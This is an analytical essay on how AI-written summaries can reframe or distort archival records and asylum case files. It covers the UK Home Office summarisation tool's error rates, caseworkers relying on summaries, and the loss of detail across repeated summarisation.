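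These figures do not measure how many summaries were wrong, because Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were justified and counted even a change of tense alone. Tense matters less in an archive, since nobody reading "the committee defers the repair" in a description of a 1911 minute will think it refers to the present. Unquantified claims and unrequested recommendations are more serious. If an inquiry reported what went wrong and deliberately recommended nothing, a summary that adds a recommendation misreports what the inquiry did.

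Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest models in their study in March 2025. Among the ten models they compared, newer ones tended to do worse than older ones, but this is weak evidence about models released since.

### Lives that turn into familiar stories

Selection and wording both affect how a life sounds when it is retold. For example, models kept turning the biographies of Havana prisoners into stories of adversity and redemption, a pattern Sanjurjo calls a hero's arc.

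A model can change the meaning of a record without inventing an event. One of the people Sanjurjo studies is Candelario Villafaña, a free Black tobacco grower from Santiago de Cuba. In 1836 the colonial authorities sentenced him to two hundred lashes and ten years in Melilla, a Spanish enclave in North Africa. A biographer could keep all of those facts and still, through their order and a few adjectives, introduce him as a hard-working farmer and end by calling him a survivor. Many of the register entries end with a release and no comment, which a writer who wants a redemption story can easily present as one.

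Sanjurjo gives no counts here either, and asking for a biography encourages a model to tell a story more than asking for a catalog entry does. A two-sentence description has little room for a narrative arc, so the problem is more likely in the biographical notes at the front of a finding aid, or when a user asks an archival assistant who somebody was.

*AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* (Sand, 2026) describes how chatbots answered a question about a document they apparently did not have. Jordan Sand, who teaches Japanese history at Georgetown University, uses a paragraph from the 1944 diary of a 16-year-old schoolgirl, Setsuko S. The paragraph is not online, and he translated it himself from a book her family printed privately in 2019. After the spring 2026 semester, he asked Google's Gemini Pro, ChatGPT and DeepSeek what she had said in her diary about Saipan, the Pacific island that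 American forces captured in the summer of 1944.

Setsuko was in the Japanese countryside, attending school and working in an aircraft factory, and was never on Saipan. In her entry for August 20, more than a month after the battle, she responded to a newspaper story about a *New York Times* report on civilians' deaths there. She resolved to be no weaker than the Japanese women who had died.

Gemini wrongly described her as a typist on the island. It quoted her diary as opening with "Now begins our cave life", words that Sand traced to an unidentified Japanese soldier's diary often quoted in popular accounts of the battle. It also described her as moving from pride and duty to "profound disillusionment", nearly the opposite of what she wrote. ChatGPT made up several lines of quotation. When Sand asked both models for sources, they added more invented details. DeepSeek correctly replied that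 it knew of no widely known or verifiable source for the diary.

These answers are primarily fabrications, but the direction they took is relevant to framing. Most English writing that connects Saipan with Japan is about the battle, so Gemini placed Setsuko in it and gave her the feelings a modern reader would expect of a witness. Sand argues that chatbots flatten history by relying on the most popular sources. His test fits that explanation, but he asked three products only one question, which implied that there was a diary to describe. The test also doesn't show how a model would summarize the entry if it had the text. The closest risk for an archive is that an assistant's search misses the right document and the model answers anyway.

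### What to compare a summary with

Some archivists would object that a model has no unframed description to depart from. The archival theorists Wendy Duff and Verne Harris hold that no description is neutral, because its writer has to choose what to mention and what to call it. *How can we improve the diversity of archival collections with AI?* (Jaillant, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) traces how others have developed this position. Michelle Caswell argued in 2021 that the archivist's supposedly objective "view from nowhere" conceals a dominant white male point of view. Jessica Tai (2023) wants archivists to reject neutrality and keep disclosing their own position to users.

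The opposing tradition goes back at least to T. R. Schellenberg's *Modern Archives* (1956). Jaillant and colleagues write that, in Schellenberg's framework, records have value independently of the archivist, whose task is to keep them intact and make them available. They also cite Mark Greene, who helped start the movement for faster processing, as evidence that archivists still disagree about whether a subjective standpoint is needed.

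Duff and Harris are surely right that every description involves choices. Even the plain summary of Mrs. Alder's note leaves out her own opinion of how she is doing, and she might well object to that. But a framing shift can be measured against the source rather than against neutral wording, by checking whether people who read only the summary reach the same judgment as people who read the whole note. An archive could give the note to one group and the summary to another, then ask both how urgently Mrs. Alder needs help.

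This comparison has a drawback, because sources have frames of their own. A prison register presents everyone in it as a criminal, so a summary that keeps the register's emphasis also keeps the officials' view of the prisoners. The summary can avoid much of this problem by attributing descriptions to whoever made them. For example, "The clerk recorded him as a thief" reports the clerk's description without endorsing it.

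Counterfactual tests check only whether a model treats two people alike, so they don't have to settle which wording is right. This makes them acceptable to both sides of the dispute, but it also limits what they can find. Llama 3 would have passed every comparison Rickman made even if it had understated everyone's needs equally, so his result rules out only a difference in how the model treated men and women.

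Swapping details is harder in historical records than in modern care notes. Changing the sex of a naval stoker in 1911 creates a record that could not have existed, so any oddity in the summary may be reasonable given the odd source. Archivists would need to choose records in which the swap is plausible, such as letters of complaint or requests for poor relief.

### Using models to revise old descriptions

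Models can also help correct slanted descriptions that people wrote. The New York Public Library starts from the premise that libraries are not neutral. Its *Inclusive & Reparative Description* distinguishes inclusive description, which is new metadata written to minimize bias and harm, from reparative description, which fixes existing metadata that is harmful, outdated or inaccurate.

Emory University tried using models on the Robert Langmuir collection, more than 12,000 photographs of African American life that a dealer had assembled. Most had no provenance beyond what was in the image. Roke explains in *Metadata Remediation through Human-AI Collaboration* that the bias often lay in a mismatch between a photograph and its description. A model that can process the images might find these mismatches, which a search of the catalog for offensive words would miss.

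Revising one photograph's record made it more respectful to its subject and more faithful to the photograph. The old title, "A Satin-Glo girl, Blanch Thompson, manager of the brown skin models", repeats the photograph's caption without saying so, which makes "girl" and "brown skin models" look like the cataloger's own terms. A person and Anthropic's Claude together produced a version titled "Promotional Portrait of Blanch Thompson, Theatrical Performer and Manager". Its description quotes the caption as a caption and explains that the Brown Skin Models were a performance troupe. However, "Theatrical Performer" is an inference, since the caption calls Thompson only a manager. Claude's unaided version also misspelled her first name in the title.

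Of 118 students and staff at Emory, 96 (81 percent) preferred the machine or hybrid text to the original, and undergraduates particularly valued the added context. One faculty member thought both the human and the machine text gave too little objective information about the image. The team also scored the machine's metadata against a published rubric, giving it 92 percent for up-to-date language but only 68 percent for accuracy, mainly because of transcription errors. People evidently prefer fuller descriptions even when about a third of them may contain a mistake.

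Claude also tended to infer personal relationships that were not clearly visible. This shifts the framing, because if a description calls two people standing together a couple, most readers will see a couple. Roke's abstract, *Metadata Remediation through AI Collaboration*, names overinterpretation as one reason the method needs human oversight.

Claude was accurate at flagging bias in the most biased material but less accurate when the problems were milder, and it tended to exaggerate how much bias there was. A high rate of false alarms is tolerable if a person reviews each one, but across 12,000 photographs that reviewing could take up much of the time the model saves.

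In *Collaborating for Change?*, an earlier study using the same collection, Osti and Roke (2024) had models assess catalog records without seeing the photographs. The models could still identify gaps and harmful language. The prompts, which Giulia Osti published as *Initial Assessment*, covered selection and wording separately. One was for scoring gaps or imbalances in how a record described people, from 1 for severe gaps to 5 for a balanced record. Another was for scoring outdated terms that could perpetuate stereotypes. Each score came with a comment of about 50 tokens, so a reviewer could see the reason for it. But the instructions warned the model that the metadata might contain harmful language, which may have encouraged it to find some.

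*Don't Erase, Inform!* (2025) describes a tool that leaves a harmful term in place and adds an explanation of its history and how people see it now. The tool combines language models with a multilingual vocabulary that researchers and heritage professionals wrote with marginalized communities, and it has processed over 7.9 million records. Keeping the term visible avoids the failure in the architecture magazine test, where Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced a slur in a transcription without marking the change. An archivist may have good reason to change a title that a cataloger wrote, but the words on the page are part of the record itself.

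Some archivists use software only to find where to start. In *A Data-Driven Approach to Reparative Description at the University of Chicago*, an archivist describes using a script to analyze more than 1,600 finding aids and plan the work, but argues that the editing can't be automated or done sensitively without careful human attention. Emory's hybrid records suggest this is too strict about drafting, since Claude helped write a better description of Blanch Thompson than the existing one. But with accuracy at 68 percent, someone still has to check the new description against the photograph before it replaces the old one.

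## Summaries that officials use in place of case files

Substitution happens when an official bases a decision on a summary that was meant only to help them read the file. Nobody then checks the summary against the file, although a careful reader who did might notice an error. A bad catalog description may cause a researcher to miss a source, but officials usually use case files to make decisions about someone's pension, care or right to stay in a country.

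Suppose an asylum seeker tells an interviewer that soldiers detained him in 2019, then corrects the year to 2018 forty pages later in the transcript. His release paper also gives 2018. If the summary includes only the first date, an official who relies on it will see a conflict between his account and his release paper, and may reject his claim as not credible. Reading the transcript would show the official that he had corrected a mistake.

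### What would count as evidence

Asking officials whether a summary influenced them is a weak test, because people often don't know what influenced them. Software logs are better because they can show whether anyone opened the transcript and for how long, although an open document doesn't prove that anyone read it. Decision letters can also provide evidence. If a letter repeats a mistake that appears in the summary but not in the file, its writer probably relied on the summary.

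Researchers could test more conclusively whether officials rely on the summaries by taking closed cases, changing or deleting one important fact in half of the summaries, and having officials decide the cases again with the full file available. If the decisions followed the altered summaries, that would show reliance. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion that the British digital rights group commissioned, calls for a simpler measure, an audit trail that records each step of a decision so that someone can verify that the official did not discard the original material.

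### The Home Office pilot

The best-documented case is the UK Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool, which condenses the transcript of an asylum interview into a short document for the official who will decide the claim. Transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot in two decision-making units over two eight-week phases. From May to June 2024, 60 decision-makers used the tool and 15 worked without it. From September to October, 45 used it and 15 did not. Across both phases, they logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without.

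Decision-makers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, or 32 percent, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 minutes with one. That average could mean that everyone read a little faster, or that two-thirds of the users read as before and the rest barely looked at the transcript. The decision-makers also reported the times themselves, and the Home Office chose the two units because they were available.

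The summaries didn't show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left references out to keep the pilot technically simple, and the Home Office said it could revisit the choice. Some users said they saved little time because there were no references. They would have had to search the whole transcript to check a single date.

Technical specialists checked each summary for accuracy before any decision-maker saw it. They removed 9 percent as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary. The true share of flawed summaries was probably higher, since reviewers tend to miss omissions.

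### Why "no effect on quality" is a weak result

The Home Office found that the tool neither improved nor harmed the quality of decisions. Reviewers sampled decisions from both groups, and a similar proportion passed in each. None of the recorded reasons for failing a decision concerned the tool.

Specialists removed the faulty summaries before officials saw them, so the pilot's result applies only to summaries that a specialist has approved. In live use, no specialist approves each summary first, so officials also receive the faulty ones.

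The groups were also too small to rule out a fairly large effect. Suppose reviewers had checked all 429 logged cases and about half of the decisions had passed. The margin of error on the difference between the groups would be:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 334 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 95) ≈ 0.11

The tool could therefore have lowered the pass rate by ten percentage points without the comparison reliably showing it. Reviewers checked only a sample, so the real margin was wider. The margin would be narrower if nearly all decisions passed, but that seems unlikely. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), a report by the government's independent borders inspector, puts the share of satisfactory decisions at 51 percent in the year to March 2025, a period that includes the pilot.

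The scores are doubtful too. They come from Calibre, the system where the Home Office records its quality checks. For the year to October 2025, Tuckett's inspectors calculated from Calibre data that 54 percent of decisions were satisfactory, while the Home Office's analysis gave 62 percent, and nobody could reconcile the two figures. Some units had also stopped checking the technical specialists' work.

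Open Rights Group's lawyers raise a more basic objection in their opinion. As they read the evaluation, it tested whether similar proportions of decisions in the two groups reached the same outcome. They would instead measure how often the summaries kept or lost the facts that matter to a claim. This measure would be more sensitive, because a summary can omit an important fact in a case that succeeds anyway on other evidence. But it would test only the summaries, so someone would still have to find out whether officials relied on them.

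Users' opinions add little to the evidence. The most quoted figure, that 23 percent were not fully confident in the summaries, represents six of 26 survey respondents. In the same survey, 11 said the summary gave them the right amount of information, and 17 would have continued to use it. The survey after the second phase drew six responses, and the Home Office left it out of the analysis. In 11 interviews, nobody thought the summary had influenced a decision.

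### Live use since April 2026

In *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to Parliament on April 20, the minister Alex Norris gave the pilot's figures of 9 and 23 percent when a member asked for the tools' error rates. The summarization tool was not yet in use. In a second answer with the same title, Norris (2026) said that it had gone into use on April 27. He added that decision-makers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim, and that regular quality checks cover whether they have considered every document submitted.

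The Home Office has publicly described the technology only as "a Large Language Model". Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Much of what is known about its live use comes from the six-month investigation behind the report, which drew on written parliamentary questions, two ministers' letters and freedom of information requests. The group campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, but the error figures it publishes come from the Home Office.

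*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026, of which 139 passed and 45 failed. Summaries that failed or raised a query went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed. The Open Rights Group concluded that 22 percent of the summaries were unfit for use after the first review and 15 percent after the second, "significantly higher" than in the pilot, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*.

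| | Pilot, 2024 | Live use, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All, before use | 203 |
| Share that failed | 9% | 22% at first review, 15% at second |
| Grounds for failing | Inaccurate or missing information | Not useful for getting to know the case, or a low score for factual consistency |

The last row makes the comparison much less clear. In live use, a summary can fail because a specialist finds it unhelpful, which was not a ground for removal in the pilot. But it can't fail simply for leaving things out. Illingworth found that one of the marking form's five criteria, relevance, covers whether the summary omits the most important facts. A low relevance score does not fail the summary. The live rate could therefore overstate or understate errors, and it doesn't show that the tool got worse after the pilot.

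The specialists still rejected a substantial share of the summaries, and they didn't always agree on which. The second reviewers passed 26 of the 56 summaries sent to them. If specialists looking for faults disagree this often, a caseworker with a deadline can't be expected to spot a bad summary on sight.

Open Rights Group says that the checks covered 0.3 percent of all summaries, which is probably too low. Its figure assumes about 70,000 cases in four months, but the Home Office hasn't published the number of summaries. Tuckett reports that fewer than 50,000 cases were waiting for an initial decision by November 2025, so 70,000 summaries by the following July would be surprising. If there were 10,000 summaries, the checks would have covered 2 percent, which is the Home Office's target for sampling decisions and interviews, but almost every summary would still have reached a caseworker unchecked.

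### Whether caseworkers still read the transcript

In Open Rights Group's legal opinion, the lawyers argue that the time saved is itself a sign that officials use the summaries in place of the transcripts. They find it hard to see how officials would save any time if they had to read the whole transcript carefully to confirm each summary, and therefore suspect that officials rely on the summaries "to a material extent". Illingworth puts it more strongly, pointing out that the 23 minutes saved were time spent reading the transcript, so officials save time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record.

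A summary sometimes replaces only a second reading of a file, because officials return to cases they already know. The Home Office says that the tool is meant partly to help them do this, and users described the summary as a refresher. Someone who interviewed the claimant three weeks ago can reasonably use a summary to remember the outline and then go to the passages that matter. This may be common, since 184 of 252 decision-makers in Tuckett's survey said that their unit always or often used an "interview-decide" model, which presumably means that the interviewer also decides the claim. These officials would already have heard the claimant's account in person before using the summary.

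But the argument is strong where one official interviews and another decides. The pilot should have separated these cases from the rest, but didn't. The same 23 minutes could amount to a third of the evidence in these cases and be harmless in the others.

Working conditions make officials more likely to use summaries in place of case files. About 84 percent of the decision-makers in Tuckett's survey thought senior managers put quantity first, and 2 percent thought they put quality first. Managers raised productivity targets in July 2025, when none of the main units was meeting its quality target. In the year or so to May 2025, decision-makers left at an annual rate of 42 percent, typically after about 11 months in the job. An official who is new and behind on targets has a strong incentive to rely on a fluent one-page summary of a 50-page transcript.

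The best argument for the tool, which also comes from this inspection, is that officials were doing this work badly before they had summaries. When a Home Office team sampled 47 decisions to grant asylum in August and September 2025, it judged that 37 had too little evidence behind them. Inspectors who examined case files found that officials had explored material facts inadequately and recorded them poorly. Only six of the 252 decision-makers surveyed that summer had ever used the summarization tool. A rushed official may still learn more from a summary with one fact missing than from a rushed reading of the file. A fair test would compare decisions made with and without the tool under the same pressure, but the pilot was too small for that.

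Evidence from live use suggests that caseworkers may be reading the summaries instead of the transcripts. They can report a bad summary to an email inbox, and Illingworth found that it received seven reports in four months. The specialists failed 30 to 45 summaries in a sample of 203, so caseworkers who compared summaries with transcripts should have found many more than seven bad ones. The inbox is weak evidence, because caseworkers may have noticed errors without reporting them, but it does not support the idea that they catch the errors.

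Ministers' answers don't resolve this, because requiring officials to read everything is different from requiring them to compare the summary with the transcript. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a June 2026 briefing, says that no such comparison is required. The regular quality check covers whether the official considered all the documents in the claim, but it doesn't cover the summary. A checker who finds the transcript listed in the file can't tell how closely anyone read it.

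### Objections and replies

English courts require asylum decision-makers to take everything material into account. Open Rights Group's lawyers conclude that a decision could be unlawful if an official relied on a summary that left out a relevant fact. They also think claimants have a right to know about the summarizing tool and to see what it wrote about them. Their opinion is advice to a campaign group, and no court seems to have ruled on these points.

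Claimants can correct the record of their interview, but they never see the summary, and the Home Office doesn't tell them it exists. In a freedom of information response that the opinion quotes, the Home Office justifies this by saying that the tool is an additional aid and the decision-maker must still review the full transcript. That justification holds only if officials don't use the summary in place of the transcript. Keeping the summary from claimants also excludes the people most likely to notice an omission. A claimant would see at once that the summary had left out the second arrest, which an official who hasn't read page 38 couldn't detect.

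The lawyers also ask why the tool writes new text at all. They suggest an index, which might tell the official that paragraphs 10, 34 and 56 mention torture. An index can miss a passage, as a summary can, but officials can't use it in place of the transcript because it contains none of the story. That seems an advantage for any office that wants to save time without replacing the transcript. In October 2026 a Home Office spokesperson described the tools as helping staff "in navigating interview records and policy information", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). An index would fit that description better than the pilot's summaries, which had no references.

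The Home Office has declined to publish the tool's prompt, citing security. It has no plans for an independent audit, saying the tools are still in early deployment, but has promised updated evaluations. Open Rights Group wants it to suspend both asylum tools until someone independent has tested them. Bot Mutiny reports that the borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for next year's inspections, but has not confirmed an investigation.

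The promised efficiency is also hard to see in the totals. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that, by the campaign group's calculation, monthly initial decisions have fallen by about 42 percent since April 2026, compared with the same months of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision has grown by 29 percent. Staff losses or a change in the mix of cases could explain this, so the figures don't show that the tool slows officials down. But a saving of 23 minutes is very small in a process that takes months.

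### Country policy and invented documents

The Home Office's second tool, Asylum Policy Search, helps decision-makers find information in the department's notes on conditions in claimants' countries. In a pilot from October to December 2024, 50 decision-makers used it and 30 did not. Users saved an average of 37 minutes per case, about 25 of them while writing the decision. They reported that it gave enough information and references for 82 percent of their queries, and the Home Office says they had to open the full policy note before relying on the tool's output.

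References make checking much easier, but nobody measured how often the answers were wrong. In a survey of pilot users, two of the 39 who replied were not confident in the tool's accuracy. Every asylum unit had the tool by July 2025. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that a minister confirmed in August 2026 that testing had ended.

An error of this kind may already have reached a decision letter. According to *СМИ* (2026), a story by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, the *Guardian* reported in July 2026 that British authorities had refused asylum to a woman and child from Morocco on the basis of a document that AI had invented. If so, officials cited the document without opening it, which is strong evidence of substitution for a single case.

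The news agency's account doesn't identify the tool, which may not have been an approved one. Tuckett's inspectors found that staff had improperly used Copilot and ChatGPT in asylum interviews and decision letters, and 38 of the 252 decision-makers surveyed said they had used AI tools other than the two official ones. Managers told the inspectors they had dealt with the cases they knew about. An office that measures only its approved tool will miss unapproved use.

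### Summaries for immigration judges

Tribunal judges who hear asylum appeals have begun to use summaries too. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that judges have received training on a restricted version of Microsoft Copilot, which produces case outlines and summaries but is not supposed to analyze evidence. It can also comment on whether a draft decision deals with all the points the parties raised. The backlog of asylum appeals nearly doubled in a year, so judges face much the same pressure as caseworkers. Barristers and AI experts object that current models are unreliable. There are no published error rates for the judges' summaries.

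Using a model to check a draft for missing points is safer than using it to summarize the file. If the model overlooks something, the judge is no worse off than before, as long as the judge doesn't treat the check as proof that the draft is complete.

A summary is probably also less dangerous in a courtroom than in an asylum office. Open Rights Group's lawyers, who are otherwise critical, accept that a summary could be invaluable to a busy judge with a lot of mostly marginal correspondence to read, because the parties or their lawyers can point out at the hearing what the judge has missed. An asylum claimant who never learns that a summary exists can't tell the caseworker what they have missed.

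## How an error could become part of institutional memory

A claimant or lawyer at a hearing can object to a bad summary. Once an office has closed the case and sent the papers to an archive, those people are usually no longer involved, and most later readers will see only a description of the papers. Institutional memory is what an organization can find out about its past from its records, descriptions and staff. An uncorrected error in a description could therefore become part of what the organization's staff believe about its past.

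The argument that this will happen has five premises:

1. Some errors survive review.
2. The archive stores them without a mark that separates them from checked text.
3. Later readers and systems rely on the description and not the source.
4. New texts repeat the error.
5. Correction becomes unlikely, above all if the source is hard to reach or no longer exists.

In the invented example of the 1911 minute, a model's summary said that the council left the drain in Tanner's Court unrepaired for lack of funds, although the minute contains no reason. Suppose a tired reviewer approves the summary and the archive puts it in the catalog. Years later, a local historian asks the archive's chatbot why the council did nothing. The chatbot finds the catalog description and replies that the council had no money, and the historian puts this in a book. If a flood has ruined the minute book by then, nobody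 can show that the reason came from a model.

### How many errors survive review

Suppose a model writes 100,000 descriptions, 9 percent are faulty, and reviewers catch 80 percent of the faulty ones. Reviewers would miss 1,800 faulty descriptions. The 9 percent is the share of summaries that specialists removed in the Home Office's asylum pilot, and the other two starting figures are assumed round numbers.

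faulty descriptions = 100,000 × 0.09 = 9,000

faults left after review = 9,000 × (1 − 0.80) = 1,800

This assumes that someone reviews every description, which few archives could afford. If reviewers see only a share s of the descriptions and catch a share c of the faults in those, the number left is:

faults left = 100,000 × 0.09 × (1 − s × c)

| Assumptions | Faults left |
|---|---|
| Reviewers see everything and catch 80% | 1,800 |
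| The same, but only 5% of descriptions are faulty | 1,000 |
| Reviewers see everything and catch 30% | 6,300 |
| Reviewers see one description in ten and catch 80% | 8,280 |

The share of the model's output that anyone reviews matters most here, followed by the catch rate. Physicians caught about 30 percent of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages, so a 30 percent catch rate is not especially pessimistic. Using a better model with nearly half the error rate also helps, but by less than switching from full review to a one-in-ten sample hurts.

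The best objection is that many machine errors follow a pattern, so an archive doesn't have to find them one at a time. In the 4-H test, for example, ChatGPT repeatedly gave wrong dates because it took them from file names. An archivist who noticed one historical photograph dated 2024 could search for all the others and correct them in an afternoon. Checking one record in ten would very likely reveal a mistake like this. But it would do little to catch a made-up reason in a single committee minute, because that error isn't connected to any other.

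Human catalogers also leave errors, and nobody reviews most of their work either. The 1,800 faults would be a new problem only to the extent that archivists describing the same material would have left fewer.

### Unmarked text

Institutions often use machine output without any indication of how reliable it is, sometimes because they don't know. According to *From Weapons to Events* (2026), a study of AI in policing, two US police departments routinely used a system to analyze body-camera audio although nobody had assessed its accuracy. Such a department could label the output as machine-made, but it couldn't tell later readers how far to trust it.

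Jana Keck, a digital historian, writes in *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory* (Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues, 2026) that some projects have used AI to generate pictures of Holocaust survivors as children from photographs of them as adults. She adds that exhibitions rarely label such images clearly. A visitor could easily mistake one for a photograph.

An archive can make this premise false more easily than the other four, by recording which descriptions a model wrote and who checked them. Keeping that information attached to the descriptions is harder. If the historian in the example copies a sentence from the catalog into a book, the "machine-generated" label stays in the catalog. A chatbot that paraphrases the sentence may also drop the label.

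A label can also give false assurance. In the example with full review, all 1,800 remaining errors would be in descriptions that someone had approved. Labeling those descriptions "AI-generated, reviewed by staff" would be accurate, but a reader might reasonably trust them more because of the label.

### Readers who don't go back to the source

The main objection to the premise about reliance is that descriptions are supposed to lead people to records. A historian who cares about typhoid in Tanner's Court will probably open the minute book, so the objection is a good one for a historian's central claims. It is weaker for a detail that someone mentions in passing, or for a manager who wants a quick answer about what the office did ten years ago.

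Some evidence suggests that people increasingly read summaries without going on to the sources. Robert Ehrenreich and Michael Haley Goldman, two other contributors to the Holocaust white paper, cite a report that almost 80 percent of arts and cultural organizations received fewer visits from traditional web searches in the first half of 2025. Over the first nine months of that year, visits from ChatGPT to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's online encyclopedia rose sharply. These figures are consistent with more people relying on summaries alone, but they do not measure it. The museum can count people who follow a link from a chatbot, but not those who read the chatbot's summary and look no further.

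People may also rely on summaries more than they realize. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants who saw AI summaries alongside user reviews were mostly skeptical of the summaries and ranked the reviews above them. Yet the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it that way, and it often influenced people who had marked it unhelpful. Online reviews are very different from archives, but the result is a reason to doubt researchers who say they only glance at the description.

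#### What a wrong summary does to memory

Staff who remember an event can catch errors in an institution's record of it, but a misleading AI summary could weaken that check by changing what they remember. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) measured how accurately models summarize short videos, then tested how an inaccurate summary affects viewers' memory of the video.

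SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes a study that used two animated clips, each about 25 seconds long, in which a car hits a pedestrian at a junction. The clips differed mainly in the road sign, which was a stop sign in one and a yield sign in the other. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarized each clip five times. The researchers asked for at least 300 words of factual, neutral text without speculation.

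Of the 20 summaries, 19 left out the collision. On average, the summaries omitted 51.6 percent of the central details, and 60 percent of the summaries added things that were not in the video, such as extra pedestrians. Each summary contained between 7 and 21 mistakes. Two clips and one prompt are far too few to estimate an error rate, and Flash-Lite is a small model. But the length of the summaries can't explain the omission, since 300 words is enough to mention the collision, which is the only event in the clip.

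In the memory experiment, 328 people watched one of the clips. One or two days later, they returned to read a summary and take a recognition test with two choices per question. The researchers had edited some summaries to give the wrong road sign. Of the people who read an accurate summary, 83.6 percent chose the right sign, compared with 44.8 percent of those who read a misleading one, which is worse than guessing. Participants had not simply forgotten the clip, since 96.6 percent of them correctly remembered whether it was day or night.

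The researchers inserted the wrong sign themselves, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a summary leaves out the collision. People might well notice an omission that large. The participants also couldn't watch the clip again, whereas an official can usually reopen a file. Earlier experiments, which Deccan Herald described in 2025, found that people who received misleading AI summaries or chats also remembered less of the true information they had read.

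These results weaken one defense of the Home Office's asylum tool, which is that officials who interviewed the claimant already know the account. If the summary gives the wrong year for an arrest, the official may come to remember that year instead. Having heard the original account protects against this only if the official also checks the transcript.

### Archival assistants

A description is harder to distinguish from its source when an archive offers a chatbot. Critics of archival assistants argue that these tools blur the distinction between finding documents and interpreting them. The European Parliament introduced Archibot under the title "Ask the EP Archives". It invited users to type a search, then told them to enter a question, and its suggestions included "What was the Maastricht Treaty?" The National Library of Luxembourg suggested that users ask its assistant, Chat, for a summary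 of what happened on January 1, 1944. NARA's demonstration of its pilot included a question about how President Kennedy's assassination affected the Cold War.

None of these is a request for a document. A historian answering the Kennedy question would choose sources, ask who made each one and why, compare them with other evidence, and read other historians' conclusions. An assistant writes a few paragraphs straight from a handful of retrieved passages. The critics worry that users will mistake the result for a complete and neutral account. Some already have. One comment on Archibot's launch praised it for making history available without an intermediary or filter.

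Records pass through several filters before they reach an answer. According to a 2024 account, Archibot based each answer on at most ten documents, drawn from 75,000 quality-checked files, or 5 percent of the 1.5 million total. Archivists had already decided which papers to keep and which to digitize. NARA's pilot called itself an "Expert Archivist" in its chats, which dismayed some of the agency's archivists.

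The critics don't want archives to give up on these tools, which can find documents on a common theme even when they share no keywords. Their proposals are mostly about presentation:

- Tell users that the assistant is good for locating material and that its historical accounts need checking.
- State before the first question how many documents the assistant can search, of what kind, and how many it uses for an answer.
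- Call the output a "document synthesis" instead of an answer, and drop slogans about talking to the archive.
- Warn about less familiar problems, such as wrong references, modern assumptions about old texts, and safety training that softens or censors a source.
- Publish how the developers built and tested the assistant, and let researchers download their chats so that they can document what they did.

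Before chatbots, tools such as catalogs left interpretation to the people using them, who had to choose a document and read it. People still misunderstood archives, and many never thought about who had selected the documents.

The proposals are sensible and easy to implement, but the ones that rely on warnings may not achieve much, because participants in *First Impressions* already distrusted the summaries and were influenced anyway. An assistant that showed the relevant passages first, and wrote a synthesis only after the user had opened one of them, would probably do more to keep people reading the sources.

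### Copying and repeated summarizing

Catalogers have long reused each other's descriptions. The British Museum's online catalog still describes thousands of satirical prints in words that the historian Mary Dorothy George wrote for printed volumes between the 1930s and the 1950s. James Baker and Andrew Salway have studied her descriptions and their continued use. This example shows how long one person's wording can last, but not how an error spreads. The entries credit George, and readers can compare her text with the print.

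Plain copying preserves an error exactly. Language models more often rewrite, so what happens to a detail depends on how many times a model processes it and on what kind of detail it is. Again with assumed figures, suppose a model keeps 80 percent of the details each time it summarizes, and that it summarizes an interview, then the summary of the interview, then the summary of that:

details left = 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.512, or about 51 percent

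The most important assumption is that the model writes each summary from the previous one. If it summarized the original interview each time, the third summary would still have 80 percent of the details. The calculation also assumes that every detail is equally likely to disappear at every step, which experiments suggest is wrong.

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a 195-word news article through a chain of 100 steps. The article, written for the experiment, was about a city's plan to renovate three libraries and contained 26 details that they tracked. At each step, Gemini 3.0 Flash received only the previous version and an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. The researchers ran the chain 100 times.

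On average, 8.8 of the 26 details survived. Nearly all of the loss occurred in the first 20 steps, after which the text settled at around nine details and 50 words. If every step had kept 80 percent of the details, less than one would have been left after 20 steps (26 × 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.3). The rate was not constant because some details are much more durable than others. The name of the city survived in every chain, and sums of money usually did too. Half of the hedges, such as a councilman's remark that the budget was "likely to increase", disappeared after one step.

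Mixing durable and fragile details changes the result even over three steps. If half of the details always survive and the other half survive 60 percent of the time, the first summary still keeps 80 percent. But the third keeps 61 percent instead of 51:

details left = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6³ ≈ 0.61

This is better than the simple calculation in quantity but possibly worse for institutional memory. Suppose a cataloger writes that a photograph is "possibly from Riverside". If a model treats the phrase as it treated the article, it will probably keep the place name and drop "possibly", so the guess will read as fact even though no one added a false word. An error in a name or a place would likewise last, while an invented reason, like the one in the 1911 summary, might well drop out.

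Ghafouri and Ferrara also found that disagreement fades. A balanced text on data privacy began with three perspectives and had fewer than one left, on average, after 100 steps. People who read the final versions rated them as more credible and polished than the originals but recalled fewer of the facts. An archive is unlikely to run 100 summaries in a row, but it could realistically run three, for example an item description, a folder summary written from the item descriptions, and a chatbot's answer based on the folder summary. The heaviest losses come early, so a short chain is enough to remove most of the hedges.

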